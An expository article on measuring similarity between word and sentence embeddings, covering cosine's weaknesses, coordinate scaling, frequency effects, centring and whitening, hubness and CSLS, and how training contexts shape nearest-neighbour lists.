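Cosine is a sensible default. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compared 19 measures on sentence vectors from 19 models, using seven datasets of human-labelled sentence pairs. The raw dot product did worst. For ten of the models, no measure beat cosine by a useful margin. For the other nine, a few directions dominated the vectors, and some other measures did better than cosine.

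### When the scale of each coordinate is arbitrary

Cosine has another weakness, unrelated to length. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) showed that some training objectives leave the scale of each coordinate free, so the cosines can change a great deal while the model's predictions stay the same. Their examples come from recommender systems, where the two tables describe users and items such as films, but the argument also applies to words and contexts.

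Suppose a model has learned the word vectors A = (1, 1), B = (1, 3) and C = (4, 1), and the context vector c = (2, 1). If we halve the second coordinate of every word vector and double the second coordinate of every context vector, the word vectors become (1, 0.5), (1, 1.5) and (4, 0.5), and the context vector becomes (2, 2).

| | A · c | B · c | C · c | cos(A, B) | cos(A, C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
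| Before | 3 | 5 | 9 | 0.894 | 0.857 |
| After | 3 | 5 | 9 | 0.868 | 0.943 |

Every product of a word vector and a context vector is the same as before, so the model makes the same predictions, but the nearest neighbour of A has changed from B to C.

The other two measures have the same problem. If one instead doubles the second coordinate of the word vectors and halves that of the context vectors, the dot products between the two tables stay the same, but the Euclidean distance from A to B rises from 2 to 4 while the distance from A to C stays at 3. The dot product of A and B rises from 4 to 13, and that of A and C from 5 to 8. The order of B and C reverses under both measures.

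Steck and colleagues prove their result for linear models that approximate a data matrix $X$ by $XAB^\top$. One common objective is to minimise

$$\|X - XAB^\top\|^2 + \lambda\,\|AB^\top\|^2$$

where the second term is a penalty on large values. The two tables $A$ and $B$ appear only as a product. One can therefore multiply any column of $A$ by a number and divide the matching column of $B$ by it without changing the objective. If the vectors have as many coordinates as there are items, one permitted scaling gives every pair of different items a cosine of exactly 0. Each item would then be similar only to itself, and a neighbour list would be a tie among all the others. In a simulation with 1,000 items in five known groups, three reasonable scalings produced very different patterns of cosines.

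A small change in the objective removes the freedom:

$$\|X - XAB^\top\|^2 + \lambda\,\bigl(\|XA\|^2 + \|B\|^2\bigr)$$

This version penalises the two sets of vectors separately. Suppose the squares of one coordinate add up to $p$ in the first set and $q$ in the second. Multiplying that coordinate by $s$ in the first set and dividing it by $s$ in the second makes its share of the penalty $s^2p + q/s^2$, which is lowest when $s^4 = q/p$. Only one scale therefore minimises the penalty, so the solution is unique apart from rotations, which do not affect cosines. Steck and colleagues leave open whether these unique cosines are also the best measure of meaning.

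Skip-gram has no such penalty, and its loss depends only on products of word and context vectors, so in principle its coordinates can have any scale. In practice, training largely determines the scale. Let $W$ and $C$ be the two tables and $G$ the derivative of the loss with respect to the products $WC^\top$. With very small gradient steps, $W$ changes at the rate $-GC$ and $C$ at the rate $-G^\top W$. $W^\top W$ and $C^\top C$ therefore change at the same rate, and their difference stays at its starting value. If both tables start near zero, they end up with almost the same spread in every direction, much as if there had been separate penalties. The cosines are then not arbitrary, though they depend on the training method as well as the text.

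Many current language models have the same freedom at their output. Just before applying the unembedding matrix, they multiply each coordinate of the contextual vector by a learned number. Doubling one of these numbers and halving the matching column of the matrix leaves every prediction unchanged, unless the same matrix also serves as the embedding matrix.

Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, extends the argument from stretching single coordinates to any linear transformation that the next layer can undo. In Cain's tests on two small image-recognition networks, such transformations changed the neighbour lists but not the predictions. The average overlap corresponds to keeping about eight of the ten neighbours, so the lists were far from arbitrary.

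Bouhsine's reply to Steck and colleagues, *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026), accepts their proof but attributes the problem to the training objective rather than to cosine. If training keeps every vector at length 1, coordinates can't be stretched freely, because stretching would change the lengths. Scaling the vectors to length 1 after training does not help, because the stretching has already changed their directions. Many models that produce sentence vectors do keep them at length 1 during training, but word2vec, GloVe and most language models do not, so the reply does not defend cosine for ordinary word vectors.

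There are two practical checks for these. Steck and colleagues suggest comparing items by the model's predictions instead of their vectors. For words, this means comparing the rows of $WC^\top$, which rescaling cannot change. A program need not build that enormous matrix, because the dot product of the rows for words $u$ and $v$ is $u^\top(C^\top C)\,v$. It does need the context table, which people often throw away. The other check is to standardise each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which cancels any stretching of single coordinates. If this changes a list substantially, the list depended heavily on the scale of the coordinates.

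### Word frequency

Dividing by length does not remove every effect of frequency. Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, trained skip-gram, GloVe and fastText on English Wikipedia and measured the cosines of random pairs of words. Pairs of frequent words had higher cosines on average than other pairs. To test whether this was because frequent words really are closer in meaning, the researchers shuffled all the words of the corpus, which kept each word's frequency but destroyed its contexts, and trained again. Pairs of frequent words still had high cosines, although there was no longer any meaning to learn. The dependence on frequency appeared with all 78 combinations of training settings they tried, and also with a measure based on Euclidean distance.

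The effect can reverse a conclusion. In another experiment, Valentini and colleagues removed sentences containing "he" from the corpus until "he" was much rarer, then compared how close various words were to "she" and "he". With GloVe, "war" and "battle" could score as more female than "hostess".

Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, found an effect in the opposite direction for contextual vectors. They studied BERT, a 2018 language model that uses the words on both sides of each position. Their data were pairs of sentences that share a word, which experts had labelled by whether the word has the same meaning in both. Counting a cosine above 0.8 as "same meaning" agreed best with the labels on the training examples. Among the tenth of examples with the most frequent words, people judged 54% to have the same meaning, but only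 25% had a cosine above 0.8. The negative relation between frequency and cosine remained after they controlled for the word's number of senses.

This is probably because the contextual vectors of a frequent word are more spread out. For each of 39,621 words, Zhou and colleagues took ten occurrences and found the smallest ball that contained their vectors. The ball's radius had a correlation of 0.62 with the logarithm of the word's frequency. Static embeddings have one vector per word and therefore no such spread, so this result is not evidence that cosine understates the similarity of frequent words in an embedding matrix. Valentini and colleagues' experiments are better evidence on that question.

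Printing each neighbour's frequency next to it makes it easier to spot when frequency is distorting the list. A list of unrelated words that are all about as common as the query is suspicious, especially with GloVe, which tends to give words of similar frequency higher cosines. Restricting the candidates to a narrower range of frequencies limits the distortion but also excludes some possible neighbours. Removing the directions that encode frequency, which are often among those along which the vectors vary most, can also help.

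### A shared mean and a few dominant directions

Word vectors are usually spread unevenly around the origin because most share a common component. This component raises all their cosines and can also change the order of a word's neighbours. Suppose the average of all the vectors in a table is (4, 0), the query is at (4, 1), and two candidates are at (4, 3) and (4, −0.5). Their cosines with the query are 0.922 and 0.933, so the second candidate is nearer. Subtracting the average leaves (0, 1) for the query and (0, 3) and (0, −0.5) for the candidates. The cosines become 1 and −1, so the first candidate is now nearer. The second had ranked higher only because it was close to the average. Subtracting the average does not change Euclidean distances between unscaled vectors.

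Mu and Viswanath (2017) found in *All-but-the-Top* that the word vectors in every set they tested shared a component, their average, which was about one-sixth to one-half as long as a typical vector. After they subtracted it, a few directions still accounted for much of the remaining variation, and the top two largely reflected word frequency. In larger models, weak directions may also reflect frequency. *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings* (2026) locates the components tied to frequent tokens among the strongest and weakest directions of the unembedding matrix (the edges of its spectrum).

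Part of the shared component may come from the optimiser used in training. With a softmax output, the updates to the rows of the unembedding matrix add up to zero, because the push towards the correct token equals the total push away from the others. Simple gradient descent therefore leaves the average row unchanged. Adam, the most common optimiser, scales each row's updates separately, so they no longer cancel. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025) identifies this as the root cause of the uneven spread and proposes using the same scaling for every row, which helps only with new models.

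For existing vectors, Mu and Viswanath propose a correction in two steps. First subtract the average $\mu$ from every vector $v$ to get $\tilde v = v - \mu$. Then find the $D$ directions $u_1, \dots, u_D$ in which the centred vectors vary most and remove them:

$$v' = \tilde v - \sum_{i=1}^{D} (u_i \cdot \tilde v)\,u_i$$

They suggest a $D$ of about one-hundredth of the number of coordinates, or about 3 for a 300-coordinate vector. The correction improved most of their test scores. When they grouped the words of one dataset into categories, the share of word2vec's words in the right group rose from 72% to 82%, while GloVe's stayed at 87%. On a scale where 100 is perfect, GloVe's agreement with human ratings rose from 46.4 to 52.0 for rare words but fell from 77.0 to 74.4 on one older dataset.

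An ordinary average counts every vocabulary entry once, so "krimuk" has as much influence as "the". Yokoi and colleagues instead weight each word by its frequency. They also tested whitening, which centres the vectors and rescales them so they have the same spread in every direction. The scores below measure agreement with human ratings of sentence similarity, where 100 is again a perfect score.

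| Correction | GloVe | word2vec |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2 | 57.0 |
| Ordinary centring | 45.2 | 55.9 |
| Weighted centring | 52.3 | 58.8 |
| Ordinary whitening | 52.2 | 56.0 |
| Weighted whitening | 66.9 | 66.5 |

Whitening also solves the scaling problem, because it gives the same cosines whatever linear transformation came before it. But in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, Ren, Sun and Liang (2025) found that whitening lowered the average score of all five sentence-vector models on which they tried it, by between 0.6 and 5.2 percentage points. Removing only the direction of the average had small effects, mostly gains of less than one point. Whitening may amplify noise, because it enlarges the weakest directions as well as shrinking the strongest. For a neighbour list computed from static word vectors, weighted centring is a reasonable first correction, and it is worth comparing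 the list with and without it.

Contextual vectors can have a more extreme problem, in which a few coordinates determine nearly the whole cosine. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured how much each coordinate contributes to the cosine between random tokens. In one layer of XLNet, a language model from the same period as BERT, a single coordinate out of 768 contributed more than 99%. When one coordinate was removed from a late layer of BERT, the new cosines explained only 5% of the variation in the old ones. The coordinates that dominated the cosine were not the ones that most affected the models' predictions. Standardising every coordinate made the cosines agree better with human judgements.

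Static vectors are much less prone to this. For word2vec and GloVe, cosines computed without the largest coordinate still explained about 99% of the variation in the original cosines. The same was true of the embedding matrices of GPT-2, BERT and XLNet. For RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, the figure was 81%.

Parupudi's quick test for dominant coordinates is to compute the share of the total variance that the largest one accounts for. When this share was above 1%, comparing the *ranks* of the coordinates instead of their values improved agreement with human labels by about 0.05 on average, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A high median cosine between random pairs is another warning sign. In *Beyond coauthorship*, a 2026 study of transportation research, the median was 0.833 for vectors of academic papers, and it fell to −0.010 after centring, removing the top direction and standardising.

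### Hubs

A hub is a word that appears in the neighbour lists of very many other words. To find hubs, a program lists the $k$ nearest neighbours of every word in the vocabulary and counts how many lists include each word $x$. This count, $N_k(x)$, is called the $k$-occurrence, and its average over the vocabulary is always $k$ because every list has $k$ places. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović showed in 2010 that hubs are common in many kinds of data with a large number of coordinates, and Dinu and Baroni studied them in word vectors in 2014.

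With many coordinates, the distances between random points become nearly equal. A point slightly closer to the average can then be the nearest neighbour of many others without being especially close to any of them. The candidate at (4, −0.5) in the earlier example had a similar advantage. Other points appear in no lists. *GICDM* (2026) reports that in the least affected of several sets of image vectors, 10% of the points were not among the five nearest neighbours of any other point.

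In *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025) counted hubs in the unembedding matrices of five language models. The table shows the largest number of ten-word lists in which any one token appeared.

| Model | Cosine | Euclidean distance | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 480 | 7,010 | 6,849 |
| OLMo-7B | 153 | 16,758 | 416 |
| OPT-6.7B | 17,868 | 49,567 | 15,035 |
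| Mistral-7B | 5,908 | 15,492 | 19,930 |
| Llama-3-8B | 9,633 | 75,630 | 34,902 |

One token appeared in more than half of Llama's nearest-neighbour lists when they were computed by Euclidean distance. Cosine gave the smallest maximum number of lists containing any one token in four of the five models, but only OLMo was nearly free of hubs, the tokens that appear in very many lists. Most hubs were junk, such as long runs of spaces, padding markers and fragments of code, and their counts did not correlate with token frequency. Distances in the matrices of OLMo, Mistral and Llama were not nearly equal, so something other than near-equal distances must also produce hubs there. Hubs can also appear late in training. Pythia had no hubs by cosine after 16,000 steps, 8 after 64,000 and 213 at the end, after 143,000.

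If the same odd token keeps appearing in the lists of unrelated words, it is probably a hub. Since so many are junk, filtering the vocabulary is the cheapest remedy. *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) divides the other remedies into centring, which removes the advantage of being near the average, and scaling, which adjusts the similarities. A popular scaling method is cross-domain similarity local scaling, or CSLS, which Lample, Conneau and colleagues introduced in 2018 for matching words between languages. Within one vocabulary it is

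$$\mathrm{CSLS}(x, y) = 2\cos(x, y) - r(x) - r(y), \qquad r(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{z \in N(x)} \cos(x, z)$$

where $N(x)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest neighbours of $x$, so $r(x)$ is their average cosine with it. A hub is close to many words and has a high $r$, which lowers its score.

Suppose the query has an $r$ of 0.50. A hub has a cosine of 0.60 with it and an $r$ of 0.70, and an ordinary word has a cosine of 0.55 and an $r$ of 0.45. The hub scores 1.20 − 0.50 − 0.70 = 0, and the ordinary word scores 1.10 − 0.50 − 0.45 = 0.15, so the ordinary word now ranks above the hub. The query's $r$ is the same for every candidate, so it does not affect the order.

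The number of neighbours in the average seems to matter little. *MINER* (2026), which uses CSLS to match captions with images, reports similar results with 5, 10 and 20 neighbours, and slightly worse ones with 1. A bigger concern is that a word can also have a high $r$ because it belongs to a tight group, such as country names. CSLS penalises such a word as it would a hub, so the original list is worth checking too.

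### Excluding the query and keeping the top $k$

One can exclude the query's close variants from the list as well as the query itself. In a language model's vocabulary, "France" with and without a preceding space can be two different tokens, and plurals and capitalised forms may take up several more places in the list. Keeping these variants shows that the model has learned they are related, while removing them leaves room for other words. Either choice is reasonable if one applies the same rule to every query.

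A list of fixed length always has $k$ words, even if only two are close to the query. It is still safer than keeping every word above some cosine, because the same cosine can mean different things in different models. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026) compares cosines with human ratings of the same sentence pairs. A cosine of 0.8 corresponded to a rating of 0.763 for one model and 0.189 for another. Printing the cosines next to the words at least lets a reader see whether the tenth neighbour is much further away than the first.

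Breaking a cosine into its terms can also show what two neighbours have in common. For vectors of length 1, each coordinate contributes one term to the cosine. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024), in *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, whiten the vectors and then rotate them to make the coordinates as independent as possible. Many of the new coordinates have a recognisable theme. After this treatment, the cosine between the GloVe vectors for "ultraviolet" and "light" is 0.485. A coordinate for words about the spectrum contributes 0.296 of that, and the next largest contribution is 0.030, from a coordinate for chemistry.

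## Reading a list: what neighbouring words have in common

Collobert and Weston printed the ten nearest neighbours of five words, including "France", in 2008. Collobert and colleagues printed new lists for the same five words in 2011 and added a list for "megabits". Both models learned vectors of 50 numbers from 631 million words of Wikipedia, using the ranking loss on windows of 11 words. The 2008 model had a vocabulary of 30,000 words and trained for about a week. The 2011 model trained for about four weeks, and its vocabulary grew from 5,000 words to 100,000 in four steps, each of which kept the vectors already learned.

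| Query | Neighbours in 2008 | Neighbours in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| france | spain, italy, russia, poland, england, denmark, germany, portugal, sweden, austria | austria, belgium, germany, italy, greece, sweden, norway, europe, hungary, switzerland |
| jesus | christ, god, resurrection, prayer, yahweh, josephus, moses, sin, heaven, salvation | god, sati, christ, satan, kali, indra, vishnu, ananda, parvati, grace |
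| xbox | playstation, dreamcast, psNUMBER, snes, wii, nes, nintendo, gamecube, psp, amiga | amiga, playstation, msx, ipod, sega, psNUMBER, hd, dreamcast, geforce, capcom |
| reddish | yellowish, greenish, brownish, bluish, creamy, whitish, blackish, silvery, greyish, paler | greenish, bluish, pinkish, purplish, brownish, greyish, grayish, whitish, silvery, yellowish |
| scratched | smashed, ripped, brushed, hurled, grabbed, tossed, squeezed, blasted, tangled, slashed | nailed, smashed, punched, popped, crimped, scraped, screwed, sectioned, slashed, ripped |
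| megabits | (not listed) | octets, mb/s, bit/s, baud, carats, kbit/s, megahertz, megapixels, gbit/s, amperes |

Both papers used Euclidean distance and called the choice arbitrary, so cosine might have changed some entries. The models' input was all in lower case, with digits replaced by "NUMBER", so "psNUMBER" stands for every numbered PlayStation.

### What the neighbours share

All ten of the 2008 neighbours of "france" are European countries. The list doesn't include French cities, French people or the word "french", although these must occur near "france" in Wikipedia far more often than "denmark" does. The 2011 list also contains only European countries, except for "europe" itself.

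The neighbours also share a grammatical form. All twenty neighbours of "scratched" end in "-ed", and neither list includes "scratch" or "scratches". Sixteen of the twenty neighbours of "reddish" end in "-ish". "Silvery", "creamy" and "paler" lack the ending but describe colours in much the same way. The models never process a word's letters, so these groups must come from context. This is also why the spellings "greyish" and "grayish" are side by side in the 2011 list.

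Grammar matters so much because the training score depends on how well a word fits the middle of a window. In "the cat scratched his arm", "grabbed" can replace "scratched", but "scratch" cannot. "Hurled" and "grabbed" are therefore neighbours of "scratched", despite having quite different meanings. "Scraped" is probably the closest to a synonym in either list.

Most neighbours of "megabits" are units of data or transmission speed, but the list also includes amperes, which measure electric current, and carats, which measure gemstones. All of them are words that follow a number. The model replaced digits with "NUMBER", so units of every kind often came after the same vocabulary entry, which probably made their contexts even more alike.

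The lists for "jesus" are harder to describe. Half of the 2008 neighbours are names, including that of Josephus, a first-century historian, and half are religious ideas such as "sin" and "salvation". A reader might call the topic Christianity, or the Bible. The 2011 list includes five Hindu deities and "ananda", the name of a disciple of the Buddha. It also includes "satan", presumably because sentences about him resemble sentences about other supernatural beings, and "grace", which could be there as a religious idea or as a first name. The 2011 neighbours of "xbox" are also mixed, and include a music player, two games companies and a brand of graphics chip as well as consoles.

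Rare words did not have obviously worse neighbours than common ones. "France" ranked 454th by frequency in the vocabulary, while "scratched" ranked 29,869th, close to the 2008 model's cut-off.

### Labelled text and a test on another task

Collobert and colleagues also listed the nearest neighbours from a network that had not been trained on Wikipedia. They trained it only on semantic role labelling, the task of marking who did what to whom, using about 950,000 words of the *Wall Street Journal* that people had labelled with these roles. The nearest neighbours of "france" were "persuade", "faw", "blackstock", "giorgi" and "shaheed", and those of "reddish" began with "widescreen", "antica" and "shabby".

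The Wikipedia corpus was more than 600 times as large as the labelled text, so this comparison doesn't show that unlabelled text is better than labels for learning embeddings. Many of the 100,000 words in the vocabulary can't have occurred in the labelled text. The newspaper articles date from 1989 and the Xbox from 2001, so the row for "xbox" still held its random starting values. The same is true of "goa'uld", another neighbour of "france" and the name of an alien race in a television series that began in 1997. Collobert and colleagues blamed the shortage of labelled text. The most common 15% of words made up about 90% of it, and many others appeared only a few times. The advantage of unlabelled text is its quantity, since labels can also produce good neighbours if they cover enough words, as Collobert and Weston had found with WordNet.

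Collobert and Weston also tested whether the vectors their language model had learned from Wikipedia helped with semantic role labelling. They started the network with these vectors instead of random ones. For comparison, they trained another version jointly on semantic role labelling and recognising related words in WordNet. The table gives the percentage of words that each network labelled wrongly.

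| Numbers per word vector | Role labels only | With WordNet pairs | With the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 16.54 | 15.46 | 14.42 |
| 50 | 17.33 | 15.17 | 14.30 |
| 100 | 18.40 | 15.17 | 14.46 |

With 50 numbers per word, adding the language model reduced the error from 17.33% to 14.30%. The best earlier result cited in the paper was 16.36%. When the network was trained on role labels only, longer vectors increased the error, presumably because the network had more numbers to fit to the same million words. With the language model, vector length made little difference.

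The gain is useful evidence because it does not depend on anyone's impression of a list, and it covers all the words of a test text rather than five chosen queries. It is also consistent with the lists, because if "spain" is close to "france", what the network learns about the roles of one should carry over to the other. However, the experiment did not isolate this effect, and the vectors may have helped in other ways.

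### How the choice of context changes the list

The definition of a word's context in skip-gram can be changed without altering the rest of the method. In *Dependency-Based Word Embeddings*, Levy and Goldberg (2014) compared three kinds of context: the five words on each side, the two words on each side, and the words with a direct grammatical connection to the word.

They explain the difference with the sentence "Australian scientist discovers star with telescope". For "discovers", a window of two words on each side contains "Australian", "scientist", "star" and "with". It leaves out "telescope", the instrument of the discovery, and includes "Australian", which describes the scientist. A parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence, instead connects "discovers" to "scientist" as its subject, to "star" as its object and to "telescope" through "with". Each context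 records the type of connection, so a word that often has "scientist" as its subject gets a different context from one that often has "scientist" as its object.

Levy and Goldberg trained vectors of 300 numbers on Wikipedia with each kind of context, and listed the five nearest neighbours by cosine.

| Query | Five words on each side | Two words on each side | Grammatical connections |
|---|---|---|---|
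| hogwarts | dumbledore, hallows, half-blood, malfoy, snape | evernight, sunnydale, garderobe, blandings, collinwood | sunnydale, collinwood, calarts, greendale, millfield |
| florida | gainesville, fla, jacksonville, tampa, lauderdale | fla, alabama, gainesville, tallahassee, texas | texas, louisiana, georgia, california, carolina |
| dancing | singing, dance, dances, dancers, tap-dancing | singing, dance, dances, breakdancing, clowning | singing, rapping, breakdancing, miming, busking |

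Hogwarts is the school of magic in the Harry Potter books. With the wide window, its neighbours are characters from the books and words from their titles. Levy and Goldberg describe its neighbours with grammatical contexts as famous schools, some of them fictional. The neighbours of "florida" change from its cities to other American states, and those of "dancing" from forms of the word "dance" to other kinds of performance. The narrow window gives results in between. For some words, such as "batman", all three lists are much the same.

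To check that this held for more than a few words, Levy and Goldberg used word pairs that people had labelled as similar or merely related. They ranked all the pairs by cosine and measured how well the ranking placed similar pairs above related ones. Grammatical contexts did best, followed by the narrow window and then the wide one. *The Role of Context Types and Dimensionality in Learning Word Embeddings* (2016) reports the same pattern. Embeddings learned with the widest windows agreed best with human ratings of topical relatedness, and those learned from grammatical contexts agreed best with ratings of similarity.

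Grammatical contexts may favour words of the same type partly because they include links made by "and". Levy and Goldberg found that many of the contexts with the highest dot products with each word were conjunctions. The top contexts for "batman" included being joined to "superman", and those for "dancing" included being joined to "singing". The words on either side of "and" usually have the same grammatical form and belong to the same general category, so people write "singing and dancing" rather than "singing and dancers".

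The parser can also introduce oddities. With grammatical contexts, the neighbours of "turing" were "pauling", "hotelling", "heting", "lessing" and "hamming". Most are scientists' surnames, as expected, but all end in "-ing". Levy and Goldberg suspect that the software sometimes mistook such names for verbs and so gave them the same wrong contexts. Shared spelling can therefore affect a list even though skip-gram itself does not process letters.

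An even narrower window can make the neighbours more alike in form than in meaning. *Rehabilitation of Count-based Models for Word Vector Representations* (2014) compares windows of one and ten words. With one word of context, the neighbours of "Baikal", the Siberian lake, were other lakes, and those of "special-needs" were other two-part words. With ten words, the neighbours of "Baikal" were words directly related to the place, and those of "special-needs" had to do with education. If every word in the same document counts as context, the neighbours should be words from the same topic, whatever their grammatical role, according to *A Primer on Neural Network Models for Natural Language Processing* (2015).

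The window size that a paper gives can be misleading. As *Redefining Context Windows for Word Embedding Models* (2017) explains, word2vec treats it as a maximum and draws the actual size at random, from 1 up to that maximum $L$. The chance that a word at distance $d$ counts as context is therefore

$$\frac{L - d + 1}{L}$$

With a maximum window of five words on each side, the adjacent word always counts, the fifth word away counts one time in five, and the average window is three words on each side. But word2vec can also drop some of the most frequent words before it forms the windows, which makes each window reach further into the original sentence. Levy and Goldberg found that this made the neighbours more topical.

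A word's neighbours depend on more than the width of the window. Collobert and Weston's windows also contain five words on each side, yet the neighbours of "france" are countries rather than French cities. This is probably because their network uses word order. Skip-gram treats "from france" and "france from" as the same pair of words, while their network can learn which words fit directly after "from".

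### Similar words and associated words

A car is similar to a bike because both have wheels and carry people. A car is also associated with petrol, but is not at all similar to it. Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2014) give this example in *SimLex-999*, where they present a test built to separate the two relations. They argued that the usual tests did not separate them. In WordSim-353, a popular set of word pairs with human ratings, "coffee" and "cup" score higher than "car" and "train". Under its instructions, raters had to treat opposites as similar.

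For SimLex-999, 500 native English speakers, told to judge only similarity, rated 999 word pairs from 0 to 6. Hill and colleagues converted the average ratings to a scale from 0 to 10 and compared them with an earlier experiment in which people saw a word and wrote down the first related word that came to mind. "Smart" and "dumb" are among the 100 most strongly associated pairs in the set, but their similarity rating is only 0.60. "Attention" and "awareness" are hardly associated, yet their rating is 8.73. Some pairs are high on both measures, such as "student" and "pupil", which have a similarity rating of 9.40.

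Word vectors did much worse on this test than on the older ones. Their correlations with the human ratings ranged from 0.098 to 0.414, while the average correlation between two people's ratings was 0.67. Every model did even worse on the 333 most strongly associated pairs, as we would expect if the models overestimate how similar associated words are.

On SimLex-999, Hill and colleagues confirmed that grammatical contexts help with similarity, but reducing word2vec's window from ten words to two made a negligible difference. An older count-based method did slightly better with ten. These results may be compatible with Levy and Goldberg's lists. Both words in a SimLex pair are the same part of speech, so a model gains nothing there by keeping nouns apart from verbs. A neighbour list draws on the whole vocabulary, so a narrow window can remove many words of the wrong type without improving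 the order of those that remain. It is safer to expect a narrow window to give neighbours of the same type than to expect synonyms.

Translation models come closer to finding synonyms. In *Embedding Word Similarity with Neural Machine Translation*, Hill, Cho and colleagues (2014) trained networks to translate English into French and then examined the vectors for the English words. The table gives three nearest neighbours by cosine, excluding plurals, for one of these networks and two models trained on English alone.

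| Query | Skip-gram | Collobert and Weston | Translation model |
|---|---|---|---|
| teacher | vocational, in-service, college | student, tutor, mentor | professor, instructor, trainer |
| eaten | spoiled, squeezed, cooked | baked, peeled, cooked | ate, consumed, tasted |
| Britain | Northern, Great, Ireland | Luxembourg, Belgium, Madrid | UK, British, America |

Skip-gram's neighbours are words that occur in phrases with the query, such as "Great" and "Northern" for "Britain". The neighbours from Collobert and Weston's model are mostly words of the same kind and form. For "eaten", they include "baked" and "peeled", which are also past participles but describe other things done to food. The translation model's neighbours are often close in meaning even when the form differs, such as "ate" for "eaten". The translation model had a correlation of 0.52 with the SimLex-999 similarity ratings,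 compared with 0.29 for skip-gram and 0.28 for Collobert and Weston's vectors. On a test of association, the best model trained on English alone scored 0.71 and the translation model scored 0.63.

Hill and colleagues also trained skip-gram and GloVe on more English text, up to 1.1 billion words of Wikipedia, which is about three times the size of the translation corpus. Both models still did worse on similarity than the translation models.

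The likely explanation is that two English words with the same French translation need to have the same effect on the network's output, so it is efficient for the network to give them similar vectors. Two words usually share a translation because they have similar meanings, but the lists also show exceptions. The French verb *gagner* can mean both "earn" and "win", and "won" was a neighbour of "earned" in the model that translated into French. It was not among the nearest neighbours in a model that translated into German, which has a separate verb for each meaning. In the German model, "padlock" was a neighbour of "castle", because German uses *Schloss* for both. These vectors were learned from pairs of translated sentences, not from unlabelled English text alone.

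Later methods have not removed associated words from the lists either. In *Distilling Semantic Concept Embeddings from Contrastively Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Li and Bouraoui (2023) compared three newer sets of vectors, all built with a knowledge base or a version of BERT. In two of them, the second neighbour of "milkman" was "milk". In the third, which they had trained to bring together words with the same properties, the neighbours were "cheesemonger", "dairyman", "barmaid", "paperboy" and "cow". The first four words name people with comparable jobs. Li and Bouraoui suggest that "cow" appears because cows are also involved in producing or delivering milk.

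### Opposites

Opposites are often close neighbours. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives the example of "the water is hot" and "the water is cold", in which "hot" and "cold" have the same context. In Li and Bouraoui's lists, the neighbours of "deepening" include "weakening" and "narrowing". The problem extends to different members of one category. *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) points out that "cat" and "dog" can have as high a cosine similarity as true synonyms, and that current transformer models have the same weakness.

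The vectors may still contain the difference between two opposites. Suppose that "hot" has the vector (10, 1) and "cold" has (10, −1), where the first coordinate stands for everything to do with temperature. Their cosine is 99/101, or about 0.98, because the first coordinate dominates it, but the sign of the second coordinate distinguishes the two words. *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry* (2026) applies this idea to the embedding matrices of GPT-2, RoBERTa and ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT. It groups the tokens into clusters and finds the main direction in which pairs of opposites within the same cluster differ.

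A probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property from vectors, can use such directions when a neighbour list can't. In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) trained probes to classify the second word of a pair as a synonym of the first, its opposite, a more general term, a more specific term or unrelated. They put each pair into short sentences such as "A and B are connected" and averaged a language model's contextual vectors over each sentence. The table gives the accuracy in the best layer, compared with 0.20 for guessing.

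| Relation | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Synonyms | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.74 |

In all three models, opposites were the easiest relation to recognise and synonyms the hardest. However, the probe used vectors from a model that had processed both words together, so the result does not show that the static vectors of "hot" and "cold" also contain the information that marks them as opposites.

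In *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026) got a different result for opposites. They trained probes on 6.8 million examples to predict the relation between two words from their vectors. Relations with a direction, such as that between a general term and a specific one, were clearer than synonymy and opposition, which hold equally in both directions. The two studies used different probes and data, so it is hard to tell which explains the different results. Both suggest that synonymy is difficult to recover from a model trained on text. Cao and colleagues consider this possible evidence against the view that distribution alone determines meaning.

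They also describe a 2021 experiment by Marcos Garcia that used distances instead of probes. In "we're going to the airport by coach", replacing "coach" with "bus" keeps the meaning, while replacing it with "bicycle" changes it. If BERT's contextual vectors reflected this, "coach" would be closer to "bus" than to "bicycle". The synonym was closer in fewer than half of such cases, compared with more than half for a set of static vectors. Garcia suggested that BERT's vectors depend too heavily on the surrounding sentence, which was the same for all three words.

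Counter-fitting is one way to remove opposites from neighbour lists. It uses lists of known synonyms and opposites to adjust the finished vectors, pulling synonyms together and pushing opposites apart. The neighbours then partly reflect those lists, so they are weaker evidence of what the model learned from text. For inspecting a model, it is usually better to leave the opposites in and remember that a neighbour can mean the reverse of the query.

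### Words with several senses

A static vector has to serve for all the senses of a word. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, found that it is roughly a weighted average of the vectors that the separate senses would have had. "Tie" can be a piece of clothing or a drawn match. If these were its only senses, then

$$v_{\text{tie}} \approx \frac{f_1}{f_1 + f_2}\,v_{\text{clothing}} + \frac{f_2}{f_1 + f_2}\,v_{\text{match}}$$

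where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the numbers of times the word occurs in each sense.

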